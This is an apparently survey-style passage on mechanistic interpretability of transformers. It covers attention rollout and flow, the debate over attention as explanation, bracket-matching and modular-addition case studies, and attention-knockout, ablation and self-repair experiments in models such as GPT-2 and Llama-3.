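$$R^{(\ell)} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right)R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

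Here *I* is the identity matrix, which represents the content each position keeps from the previous layer. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of $R^{(\ell)}$ estimates how much of the content at position *i* after layer $\ell$ comes from input token *j*.

Flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, it calculates the largest amount that could flow between that token and the chosen output position without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

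Take the text "Ada Lovelace wrote", with each word as one token. In layer 1, "Lovelace" puts 0.8 of its weight on "Ada" and 0.2 on itself, and the other two words attend only to themselves. In layer 2, "wrote" puts 0.9 on "Lovelace" and 0.1 on "Ada". The two methods give these scores for the final vector at "wrote":

| | Ada | Lovelace | wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
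| Rollout | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Rollout gives "Ada" 0.05 directly and 0.18 through "Lovelace". Flow gives it 0.05 directly and 0.40 through "Lovelace", because the smallest capacity on that route is 0.40. Flow scores can add up to more than one because the method calculates each token's maximum separately. Both methods show that "Ada" contributes a good deal to "Lovelace" in layer 2, which the raw weight doesn't reflect.

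*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer reliability, reports that rollout and flow both agreed with the model's predictions better than raw attention did. Rollout tends to pick out a few tokens sharply, while flow spreads influence more broadly. But on images with several objects, rollout often gives noisy maps that don't depend on which object the model is identifying.

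Both methods still treat attention weights as amounts of information. They ignore the feed-forward blocks and the length and direction of value vectors. They also assume each position keeps exactly half of its earlier content in every layer. A no-op sink therefore gets a large score even though it contributes almost nothing, and the error can build up across layers.

Barbero and colleagues derive a related formula that also multiplies attention weights along every path from one token to another and adds the results. It includes a constant for how much each layer can magnify a change, and it gives an upper limit on one token's influence rather than an estimate. The limit leaves out a token's effect on the attention weights themselves.

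### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued over many of these problems in work on text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights can explain a prediction only if they agree with other measures of importance and different weights would have led to a different prediction. They tested this mainly on models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time.

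According to Mondal and Jagtap's summary, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Jain and Wallace could also construct very different attention patterns that left the prediction almost unchanged.

Attention weights can differ from the information a head moves partly because information mixes between positions. In a recurrent network, the vector at each word contains information from its neighbours, so several positions may hold similar value vectors. If two positions hold the same value vector, moving all the weight from one to the other changes the attention map but not the head's output.

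Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and checked whether the decision changed. Higher weights tended somewhat to matter more, but ranking the weights by gradients often predicted their effects better than ranking them by size. They concluded that attention is only a noisy guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for each example separately while leaving the rest of the model as it was. An alternative pattern found in this way need not be one that any trained model would produce. They proposed four tests:

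- **Uniform weights:** replace attention with a plain average, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
- **Random seeds:** train the model several times, to see how much its attention varies by chance.
- **Frozen weights:** give the attention weights to a simpler model that can't mix information between words, to see whether they help it.
- **Adversarial training:** train a whole new model to make similar predictions with different attention.

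The adversarial models sometimes reached similar predictions with different attention weights, but those weights were less useful to the simpler model than the original ones. This suggests that the original weights contained information about which words matter for the task.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention patterns can produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith showed that large weights don't reliably mark the inputs a decision depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that neither result makes attention useless, and that whether it counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Attention has to meet a lower standard to give a plausible account of why a prediction makes sense than to give a faithful account of how the model computed it.

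A claim that the algorithm changed between layers needs an explanation faithful to the model's computation. Later work on transformers gives more specific reasons for caution about attention maps. An attention sink may do nothing or may broadcast information, and value vectors can help distinguish the two cases. Researchers still use attention maps widely to examine and debug models, but Fesser and colleagues needed interventions to confirm what their sinks did. The maps are also limited in theory, because a model can be accurate without having a readable attention pattern.

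## Do different attention patterns imply different algorithms?

Researchers can test this by training several networks on the same small task. If two of them solve it with very different attention patterns, researchers can check by other means whether their algorithms also differ. They have used bracket matching and addition on a clock face as test cases. These experiments compare separately trained models, so they give only indirect evidence about changes across layers within one model.

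### Matching brackets

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings of brackets. With round and square brackets, it includes "[()]" but not "([)]". In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a bounded version, which limits how many brackets can be open at once. Their networks learned to predict the next bracket. A closing bracket must match the last bracket that is still open, so after "([()]" the only one allowed is ")".

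The standard way to match brackets is with a stack. A program puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the top bracket always determines which closing bracket is allowed. A transformer could do something similar by attending to the last unclosed bracket and copying its type. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported attention heads with this pattern in 2020, which might suggest that transformers match brackets with a stack.

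But very different attention patterns can also solve the task. Suppose the first layer computes each bracket's type and nesting depth. In the second layer, each opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and its partner contributes the negative of that vector. Matched pairs then cancel, leaving only the unclosed brackets. The table shows two attention patterns for the last position of "([()]", omitting the start-of-text token. Here $r_1$ and $r_3$ stand for round brackets at depths 1 and 3, and $s_2$ for a square bracket at depth 2.

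| | ( | [ | ( | ) | ] | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector | $r_1$ | $s_2$ | $r_3$ | $-r_3$ | $-s_2$ | |
| Even attention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | $0.20\,r_1$ |
| Attention to the innermost pair | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.04 | $0.04\,r_1$ |

The second pattern puts 88% of its weight on a pair that has no effect on the head output. The outputs from both patterns point in the direction of $r_1$, and normalisation gives them the same length, so the feed-forward block receives the same information and can predict ")". When several brackets are open, the block can use the current depth to identify the last one.

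### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues prove that a class of two-layer transformers needs this kind of cancellation to predict optimally on strings of every length. If a matched pair made even a small contribution to the head output, inserting the pair thousands of times would make that contribution outweigh everything else, and after normalisation the network could no longer tell which bracket was still open.

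For a pair to cancel, the attention weights and the value vectors have to fit together. If the opening bracket gets three times the weight of its partner, the partner's value vector must be three times as long and point the opposite way. The value vectors are the same for every position that reads them, so the ratio of the two weights must be the same too. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition:

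$$(e_o - e_c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e_r - e_s) = 0$$

Here $e_o$ and $e_c$ are the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its partner, $e_r$ and $e_s$ are its vectors for any two closing brackets that might supply the query, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The condition constrains only the gap between the two scores in a pair, so the network can still favour deep pairs, shallow pairs, one type of bracket or nothing.

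The theorem assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, that the network fully normalises the head output, and that error is measured by squared difference. Balance is necessary if every bracket makes some contribution after normalisation. It is sufficient for a particular construction in which the vectors for different brackets are linearly independent and the feed-forward part has six layers. A second theorem covers networks nearly optimal on strings of length *N*. It allows each pair to leave a trace of at most a constant divided by *N*, relative to the rest of the sum, but it requires an error that shrinks exponentially with *N*, which ordinary training may not reach.

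Attention spread evenly across tokens meets the balance condition. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate these languages at any length with even attention and no information about position, as long as the text begins with a starting token. Without that token, a string and the same string written twice would give identical averages.

At one level of description, networks that meet the condition share an algorithm, since they all cancel matched pairs and work from what is left. Within the class that the theorem covers, even a network that attends mostly to the last open bracket must cancel matched pairs, because softmax gives every other bracket a little weight and those small contributions would otherwise add up in a long string. An attention pattern that looks like a stack can therefore show only part of how the network gets its answer.

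### Attention in trained bracket networks

Training might still favour the stack-like pattern. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four open at once. All the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training, but most did not have a stack-like pattern in the second layer. Networks whose attention was fixed to be uniform scored above 99%.

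The patterns also varied between networks of the same design. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between the resulting attention patterns on a string of 16 brackets. The average difference was 2.20 for networks given information about position and 2.27 for networks without it. Patterns drawn at random differed by 2.85, so knowing one network's attention pattern revealed little about another's.

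These large differences come from standard networks, whose first layers don't have to meet the theorem's conditions. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. They suggest that training could vary less with this constraint. Changing the learning rate or the way the first layer encoded type and depth still produced visibly different attention patterns.

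None of the standard networks had learned a fully general procedure, and their accuracy was far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Networks that violated the balance condition more severely tended to be less accurate. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the prediction when a nested group of matched brackets appeared at the front of the string. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings. Balance depends on value vectors as well as attention weights, so it reflected something about the procedure that an attention map would not show.

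The same reasoning applies to layers within one network. If two layers had the two patterns in the table, a plot would show attention moving from an even spread to the innermost pair, even though both layers produced the same information. Wen and colleagues did not find such a pair of layers, and their experiments compare networks in which the second layer always performs the same function.

Conversely, Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers can compute different functions even if they share whichever single weight matrix one inspects. The proof works by removing connections from a large random network, so it doesn't show whether training tends to produce such transformers.

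### The Clock and the Pizza

In modular addition, by contrast, a change in attention had seemed to produce a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* mostly studied one-layer transformers that added two numbers from 0 to 58 and kept the remainder after dividing by 59. The networks often placed each number *a* on a circle at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and the whole number *k* sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. A network usually had several circles with different values of *k*.

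Adding the two angles, as a Clock network does, requires multiplication. The formula for the first coordinate shows why:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

Learned attention lets a head multiply because the attention weights and the value vectors both depend on the input. With constant attention, the head can only add the two value vectors.

A Pizza network gets around this by taking the midpoint of the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 sit at 270° and 150°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, or 60°, the position of 2. The pair 1 and 1 has the same answer, since its midpoint is at 30° and doubling this also gives 60°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The feed-forward block can double the angle using only absolute values, because $|\cos t|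 - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

The weakness of this method is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint at the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 should give 8, while 2 and 8 should give 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. This leads to different formulas for the score that each network gives to a possible answer *c*:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

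The extra factor lowers a Pizza network's confidence in the answer as the two numbers get closer to opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. A constant-attention network was right 32.8% of the time when it could use only one circle and 91.4% with three. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores for a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

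### From constant to learned attention

To see what determined the algorithm, the experiments blended constant and learned attention:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

Here *M* is the learned attention pattern, *J* is a matrix of ones, and α runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (fully learned attention). Each trained network was then classified using two measures.

**Gradient symmetricity** is the average cosine similarity between two gradients of an answer's score, one with respect to the first number's vector and the other with respect to the second's. A Pizza network works from the sum of the vectors, so the two gradients should be nearly identical and the measure close to 1.

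**Distance irrelevance** asks how much the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. If $L_{i,j}$ is the score for the correct answer to $i+j$, the measure is

$$q = \frac{\tfrac{1}{59}\sum_d \operatorname{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\operatorname{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

where *std* is the standard deviation. If the difference *d* explains nearly all the variation, *q* is close to 0, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula predicts.

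| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.99 | 0.17 | Pizza |
| Learned attention | 0.33 | 0.85 | Clock |
| Learned attention, much wider network | 0.995 | 0.156 | Pizza |

Among networks that used circles, Pizza was typical when α was low and Clock when it was high. The switch from Pizza to Clock came at a higher α in wider networks, probably because a wider network has a more capable feed-forward block. In the extreme case in the last row of the table, after several attempts, training produced a Pizza network with fully learned attention and eight times the usual width. So even in the original account, the type of attention did not determine which algorithm a network used.

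### Two networks with the same geometry

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm. They also trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, and looked at what the feed-forward block receives after attention, which is where Clock and Pizza should differ. Their starting point is an earlier finding that the input to most neurons in this block is approximately

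$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers on one circle, and the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ set which values of *a* and *b* the neuron responds to most.

Their theorem considers all the neurons that use the same circle, and assumes that the two phases follow the same distribution and vary continuously. If the phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to these neurons depend only on two quantities:

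$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\;\; \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)$$

These are the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, apart from a factor of two, and they fill a disc. Otherwise, the inputs depend on all four of $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$, which trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A Clock network would produce a circle at this stage, which the theorem rules out.

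The theorem follows quickly from the formula for the cosine of a sum. It excludes the Clock because the neurons it describes add a term in *a* to a term in *b* and never multiply them. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether trained networks have such neurons.

To check, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two of the original trained networks, one classified as Pizza and one as Clock. For one circle in each, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. In both networks, the first two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. A network that simply added the two input vectors gave the same result. A network that instead received the two vectors side by side needed four directions, each explaining about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

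They then collected statistics from 703 trained networks (703 of each kind, according to the appendix). For every neuron, they recorded which pair of numbers activated it most. If the phases are equal, the two numbers in that pair should be equal. With both kinds of attention, the two numbers were close to equal for most neurons. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the distance between the two kinds of attention was 0.02 to 0.03, and the distance from either to the side-by-side network was 0.17 to 0.21. The small difference between the two kinds of attention was still statistically significant.

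In a further test, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks with one to three layers from 100 random starting points each and counted the holes in the shapes formed by the networks' vectors. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. Both kinds of attention mostly produced a disc in the first layer and a disc or a circle in later layers. Small holes are hard to detect with this method, so some of the later discs may be circles.

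### Does the same geometry mean the same algorithm?

Two networks can represent the same quantity at one stage and use it differently afterwards. In both the Clock and Pizza accounts, the numbers start on circles, and nobody took this as proof that the algorithms were the same. The new result is stronger because it concerns the stage where the accounts differ. It is good evidence that networks with learned attention do not turn the input into a clean circle before the feed-forward block.

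The small part of the variance outside the disc could still matter. A network that relied only on the disc should do worst on nearly opposite numbers, because their midpoints lie close to the centre. But in the original experiments, a learned-attention network limited to one circle was equally accurate whatever the difference between the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in learned-attention networks respond to $a+b$ directly, which requires multiplication, and they describe attention as a weak source of that multiplication. Removing everything outside the two main directions and checking whether the answers change would show how much the network relies on what was removed.

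The original measures still detect a difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of two numbers and an answer, instead of a random sample of 100. On average, it separated learned from constant attention, with a distance of 0.77 between the two distributions. Distance irrelevance separated them less well, at 0.21. Neither measure classified every network correctly, and learned-attention networks covered a wide range. Both kinds of attention were also far from the network that only added the input vectors, at 0.98 and 1.28 on gradient symmetricity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all three are nearly the same.

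Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and hypothesize that even the side-by-side network shares the algorithm, because every network they studied maps a torus to a circle. That map is modular addition itself, expressed geometrically, so any network that solves the task in this form would count as sharing the algorithm.

The evidence therefore suggests that the networks differ in degree. The two kinds of attention mostly produce the same disc, and learned attention adds a varying amount of multiplication. This undermines the claim that attention selects between two separate algorithms, but the networks may still differ in steps that matter.

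On either account, the attention pattern was a poor guide to the algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that networks with fixed, equal attention weights and networks with learned weights ended up with much the same procedure. On the original account, the wide network used the Pizza algorithm even though its attention was learned. Researchers on both sides had to use gradients, output scores and the geometry of internal vectors to identify the algorithm. Most of the disputed networks have a single attention layer, so they can't show what a shift between layers means. But the same methods could compare what two layers of a larger model do with their inputs.

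### Changing only the feed-forward block

A change elsewhere in the network can also change what attention does. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers with four heads to add 7 to a three-digit number, one digit at a time, starting with the ones. For 593, the network reads 3, 9, 5 and writes 0, 0, 6, 0. At each position it must add 7, add a carried 1 or copy the digit.

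Some networks had an ordinary feed-forward block. Others had a mixture of experts, which divides the block into smaller ones and sends each token to one of them. These networks had four experts, each a quarter as wide as the ordinary block, so both designs had about the same number of parameters. Both solved the task perfectly. Smithline and Mascioli then removed the output of the feed-forward block and measured how many digits were still right, averaging over five training runs.

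| Feed-forward block | Digits correct without it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% |
| Ordinary, a quarter of the width | 23.7% |
| Mixture of experts, learned routing | 44.3% |
| Mixture of experts, random fixed routing | 49.1% |

Attention contributed more in networks with experts. Part of the difference came from giving each token a smaller feed-forward block, and the rest from dividing tokens among experts. Random routing had about the same effect as learned routing. Letting each token use two experts reduced the figure for attention to 18.7%. The experts could solve the task without trained attention, since a network with its attention frozen at random values still learned it perfectly. Smithline and Mascioli suggest that training makes a network rely more on attention when its feed-forward block is restricted.

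There is less evidence about attention patterns. Heatmaps suggest that heads become more specialised in networks with experts, but the paper does not measure this difference in the weights. It does measure how much each head contributes to the correct digit. For the tens and hundreds, the strongest head supplied 29% of attention's total contribution in ordinary networks and 63% in networks with experts, compared with 25% if all four heads contributed equally.

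The effect also depended on the task, since attention could take over only the work it was able to do alone. On addition modulo 113, removing the feed-forward block left accuracy at 7.5% in the model with experts and 1.3% in the model with an ordinary block. On a counting task, the figures were 12.0% and 11.5%.

These results don't show that the algorithm changed. Both kinds of network might compute the same carries and add the same amounts, with attention doing more of the steps in one than in the other. The layers of a larger model could differ in a similar way if its feed-forward blocks did more of a shared job at some depths than at others, but Smithline and Mascioli tested only one-layer networks.

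## What does blocking attention at chosen layers show?

Blocking attention at chosen layers shows whether a model needs to move information along a particular route at those layers, which an attention map can't show. But it doesn't show what the model does with the information once it arrives, so it only partly answers whether the algorithm has changed.

### How attention blocking works

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed the method under the name "attention knockout". It has four steps:

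1. Choose a position that reads, the positions it should stop reading, and the layers in which to stop it.
2. In every head of those layers, set the attention scores for the blocked positions to minus infinity (in practice, a very large negative number) before the softmax.
3. Apply the softmax. The blocked positions get a weight of zero, and the other weights grow until they again sum to one.
4. Run the rest of the model as usual and measure how much the output changes, for example in the probability of the right answer.

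If *B* is the set of blocked positions, each remaining weight becomes

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\sum_{m\in B}\alpha_{im}}$$

If a head has attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three positions, blocking the first changes the weights to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. This removes the first position's contribution and makes each of the other two contributions two and a half times as large, and either change could affect the answer.

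Attention sinks make this problem worse. Suppose a head has nothing to move, so it puts 0.98 of its weight on a first token with a tiny value vector. Blocking that token multiplies the other weights by 50, so the head starts to write a lot. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that cutting off the start-of-text token badly damaged Llama models' arithmetic, so they never blocked attention to it.

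Another option is to set the value vectors of the blocked positions to zero, which leaves the other attention weights unchanged. The head's output is then missing a part that later layers may use, so the model is still in a state that would not normally occur.

Controls help distinguish the effect of losing a particular route from general damage. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between named options, also blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests whether certain heads link a cultural identity to an item associated with it by blocking the route between the identity and the item in those heads. As controls, it blocks the route between the item and an identity that doesn't go with it, and blocks the original route in an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

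The choice of measure can also distort comparisons. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the relative change in the log probability of the right answer, and cautions that this measure exaggerates effects in confident models. A fall of 0.1 is a 100% change if the log probability starts at −0.1, but only a 10% change if it starts at −1.

### Removing a whole head

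Blocking attention removes one route through a head and leaves its other routes open. Ablating a whole head removes everything it writes, so researchers have to choose a replacement. The simplest is a vector of zeros. Alternatives are the head's average output over many prompts (mean ablation) or its output on another prompt (resample ablation).

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpretability in the Wild* why replacing a head's output with zeros can mislead. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output as a constant. The researchers instead used the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes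 the information that one name appears twice.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the chosen prompts. For example, replacing an activation with its average over addition problems removes the particular numbers but keeps the information that the task is addition. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes fitting the replacement by optimisation instead of taking an average. The fitted vector may still be one that no real prompt produces.

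### Sweeping through the layers

A sweep repeats the experiment, blocking attention at more layers each time. It can block layers 1 to *k* while increasing *k*, or block layer *s* and every later layer while decreasing *s*. Together, the two sweeps can locate the layers where a position reads a given piece of information.

Suppose a model with eight layers is given the prompt "France has as its capital". To answer "Paris", the model must move information from "France" to the last position. The table shows where each sweep first makes the model fail, for three ways the model might work.

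| Where the last position reads "France" | Blocking layers 1 to *k* | Blocking layers *s* to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 only | Fails once *k* reaches 5 | Fails once *s* falls to 5 |
| Layers 3 and 6, and it needs both | Fails once *k* reaches 3 | Fails once *s* falls to 6 |
| Layers 3 and 6, and either is enough | Fails once *k* reaches 6 | Fails once *s* falls to 3 |

If the two sweeps meet at one layer, the model reads "France" there. If they fail at different layers, the order shows whether the model needs both readings or just one of them. Blocking one layer at a time would identify layers 3 and 6 if the model needs both, but it would identify neither if either one is enough.

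Sweeps can still miss an indirect route. If "has" picks up information about France in layer 2, the last position can get it from "has" in layer 6, even when its attention to "France" is blocked at every layer. Huynh and colleagues found a similar route in Qwen2.5-VL, where information from images passed through question tokens.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used both sweeps on a 32-layer model in which certain trigger tokens make the output change language. Blocking access to the trigger from the first layer suppressed its effect, however many further layers the block covered. Blocking access only in the late layers had no effect. Tests of single layers suggested that layers 0 and 17 are critical, which fits a model that needs to read the trigger more than once.

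### Recalling a fact

Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout to study how two older models, GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers), complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They called "Beats Music" the subject and the other words the relation. For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, and blocked attention from the last position to either group of words. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

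Blocking the last position's attention to the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered that probability by up to 60%, mainly in the middle and upper layers. The last position therefore depends on the relation first and the subject later. This shift appears in the effects of blocking, not just in attention weights. The order was the same whether the subject came first in the sentence or later.

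Some of the effect came from blocking the first position rather than the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. The two peaks remained, so the order of events is better supported than the size of the effects.

The effect also depended on how many layers were blocked. Blocking attention to the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 made no clear difference, perhaps because the model uses it over several layers. Blocking more layers had larger effects but made it harder to tell where the model uses the relation. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that even a wide block can't undo a transfer of information that took place in an earlier layer.

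Their account has three steps. First, early feed-forward blocks add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Next, the relation reaches the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the right fact from the subject's vector.

Other interventions supported this account. Removing ten early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token cut the share of subject-related words decodable from that token's vector by about 88%, while removing attention there cut it by less than 30%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, at least one attention layer produced an update whose top-ranked word was the model's final answer. This fell to 30.2% when attention from the last position to the subject was blocked. The account therefore explains many of the sentences, but not a substantial minority.

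If the account is right, the shift in attention from relation to subject is part of one algorithm, because the later heads depend on the relation to select which fact to retrieve. An induction head similarly depends on information written by an earlier head.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT-type models but found that Qwen-type models rely more on attention to recall facts. This finding concerns which components supply the fact and doesn't establish whether Qwen models also read the relation before the subject.

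### When the rest of the model compensates

Blocking attention may have little effect because the blocked connection didn't matter, or because another part of the model compensated for its loss. Wang and colleagues found this kind of backup in GPT-2 small. Attention heads they called name movers normally copy a name, such as "Mary", to the output. When they removed those heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so.

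In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using the same kind of factual sentence as Geva and colleagues. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In two examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer. Feed-forward blocks that normally reduce the leading answer's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability, also reduced it less. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

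Compensation can occur without a backup head. Suppose one component raises a logit by 1 and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the earlier component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar responses in ordinary runs. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Some of what looks like self-repair may therefore be this normal correction, which shrinks when there is less to correct.

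Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads in several model families. They compared the change in the right answer's logit with the change in what the head itself contributed to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Across ordinary text, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution.

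Normalisation was one cause, because removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalisation then magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. In one head of Pythia-160M, the magnification occurred on 100% of the tokens examined with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation.

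They recommend holding the normalisation factor at its original value, changing only selected paths out of a head, or avoiding zero ablation. These remedies reduce the disturbance but don't stop later heads and neurons from responding. In GPT-2 small, for example, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the removal of the name movers to two heads that normally make the right name less likely. The backup heads work by a different mechanism, so a single correction is unlikely to deal with every kind of compensation.

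Blocking the same route in all later layers stops later heads from reading the missing information for themselves, but it also disturbs the model more. Compensation is a particular problem for claims about algorithms because the blocked model may follow a procedure that the normal model doesn't use, so the block itself could have caused a change found afterwards.

### Adding numbers in Llama-3

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, looked for the depth at which Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, no longer needs to read other positions to add two numbers. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 214+305 = ", with sums from 200 to 999, each a single token in this model. The model answered about 99% of the prompts correctly.

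In one test, Yan used activation patching, copying the residual stream after a given layer from a donor run into a receiving run with a different sum. The table shows how often the receiving run then gave the donor's answer.

| What Yan copied | Up to layer 16 | From layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| The last position only | 0% | 100% |
| All other positions | About 99% | About 0% |

In another test, Yan set the output of every attention layer to zero from a chosen layer onwards, at all positions, moving the starting layer back from the last layer. This removes all attention in those layers instead of blocking particular routes. On problems that the model normally got right, accuracy was at least 99.9% without attention in layers 18 to 32, but about 0% when attention was also removed from layer 17.

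Yan places the boundary at layer 16 in some passages and layer 17 in others, and numbers the layers from 1 in the main text but from 0 in an appendix. The two tests are consistent if the 17th layer is the last one that must read other positions.

Removing so much attention could have damaged the model, which might account for some of the collapse at layer 17. But damage can't explain why the model still answers correctly without attention from layer 18 on. A backup head can't explain it either, because no attention head was working in those layers. The last position must already have held everything the model needed to answer. In the patching test, changing the other positions after layer 17 made almost no difference, even with attention working normally.

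Mamidanna and colleagues had found nearly the same boundary in the same model, using sums of three numbers from 0 to 100. After a chosen number of layers, they replaced the vector at each position with its average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The average keeps the form of the task but removes information about the other numbers. The model still worked when the replacement covered the first 15 layers, but failed when it covered the first 16.

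They then let the last position attend to the others only in the 16th and 17th layers. This reduced model solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. The numbers can therefore stay at their own positions for almost half the network and then reach the last position in two layers. This is evidence against a procedure in which the model must add the first two numbers at an earlier position and the third one later.

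Simply blocking attention would have been misleading here. When Mamidanna and colleagues did this instead of using averages, letting each position in the first 15 layers read only itself and the start-of-text token, the reduced model solved none of the problems. It probably failed because blocking removes general information that early layers exchange and that averaging preserves, such as what kind of calculation is coming.

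The same difference may explain why blocking the last position's attention in the 14th layer alone harmed the full model on problems of the form A − B − C, while the reduced model, which moves no particular numbers in that layer, still solved 99.5% of those it normally got right. Perhaps the 14th layer carries information about the minus signs, which the averages also preserve.

Only a few heads were essential for the transfer. For sums of three numbers, Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of the 64 heads in the 16th and 17th layers and keep 95.5% accuracy. Of the five remaining heads, two in the 16th layer attended to the second and third numbers, and one in the 17th attended to the first. Much later in the network, two heads whose outputs pointed to the right answer attended mainly to the start-of-text token.

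An attention plot of these heads would show a shift from the numbers to an attention sink. The blocking results suggest that this shift happens because the last position has already gathered its inputs. Gathering numbers and then adding them are two steps of one algorithm, so neither study shows that the model switched to a different one.

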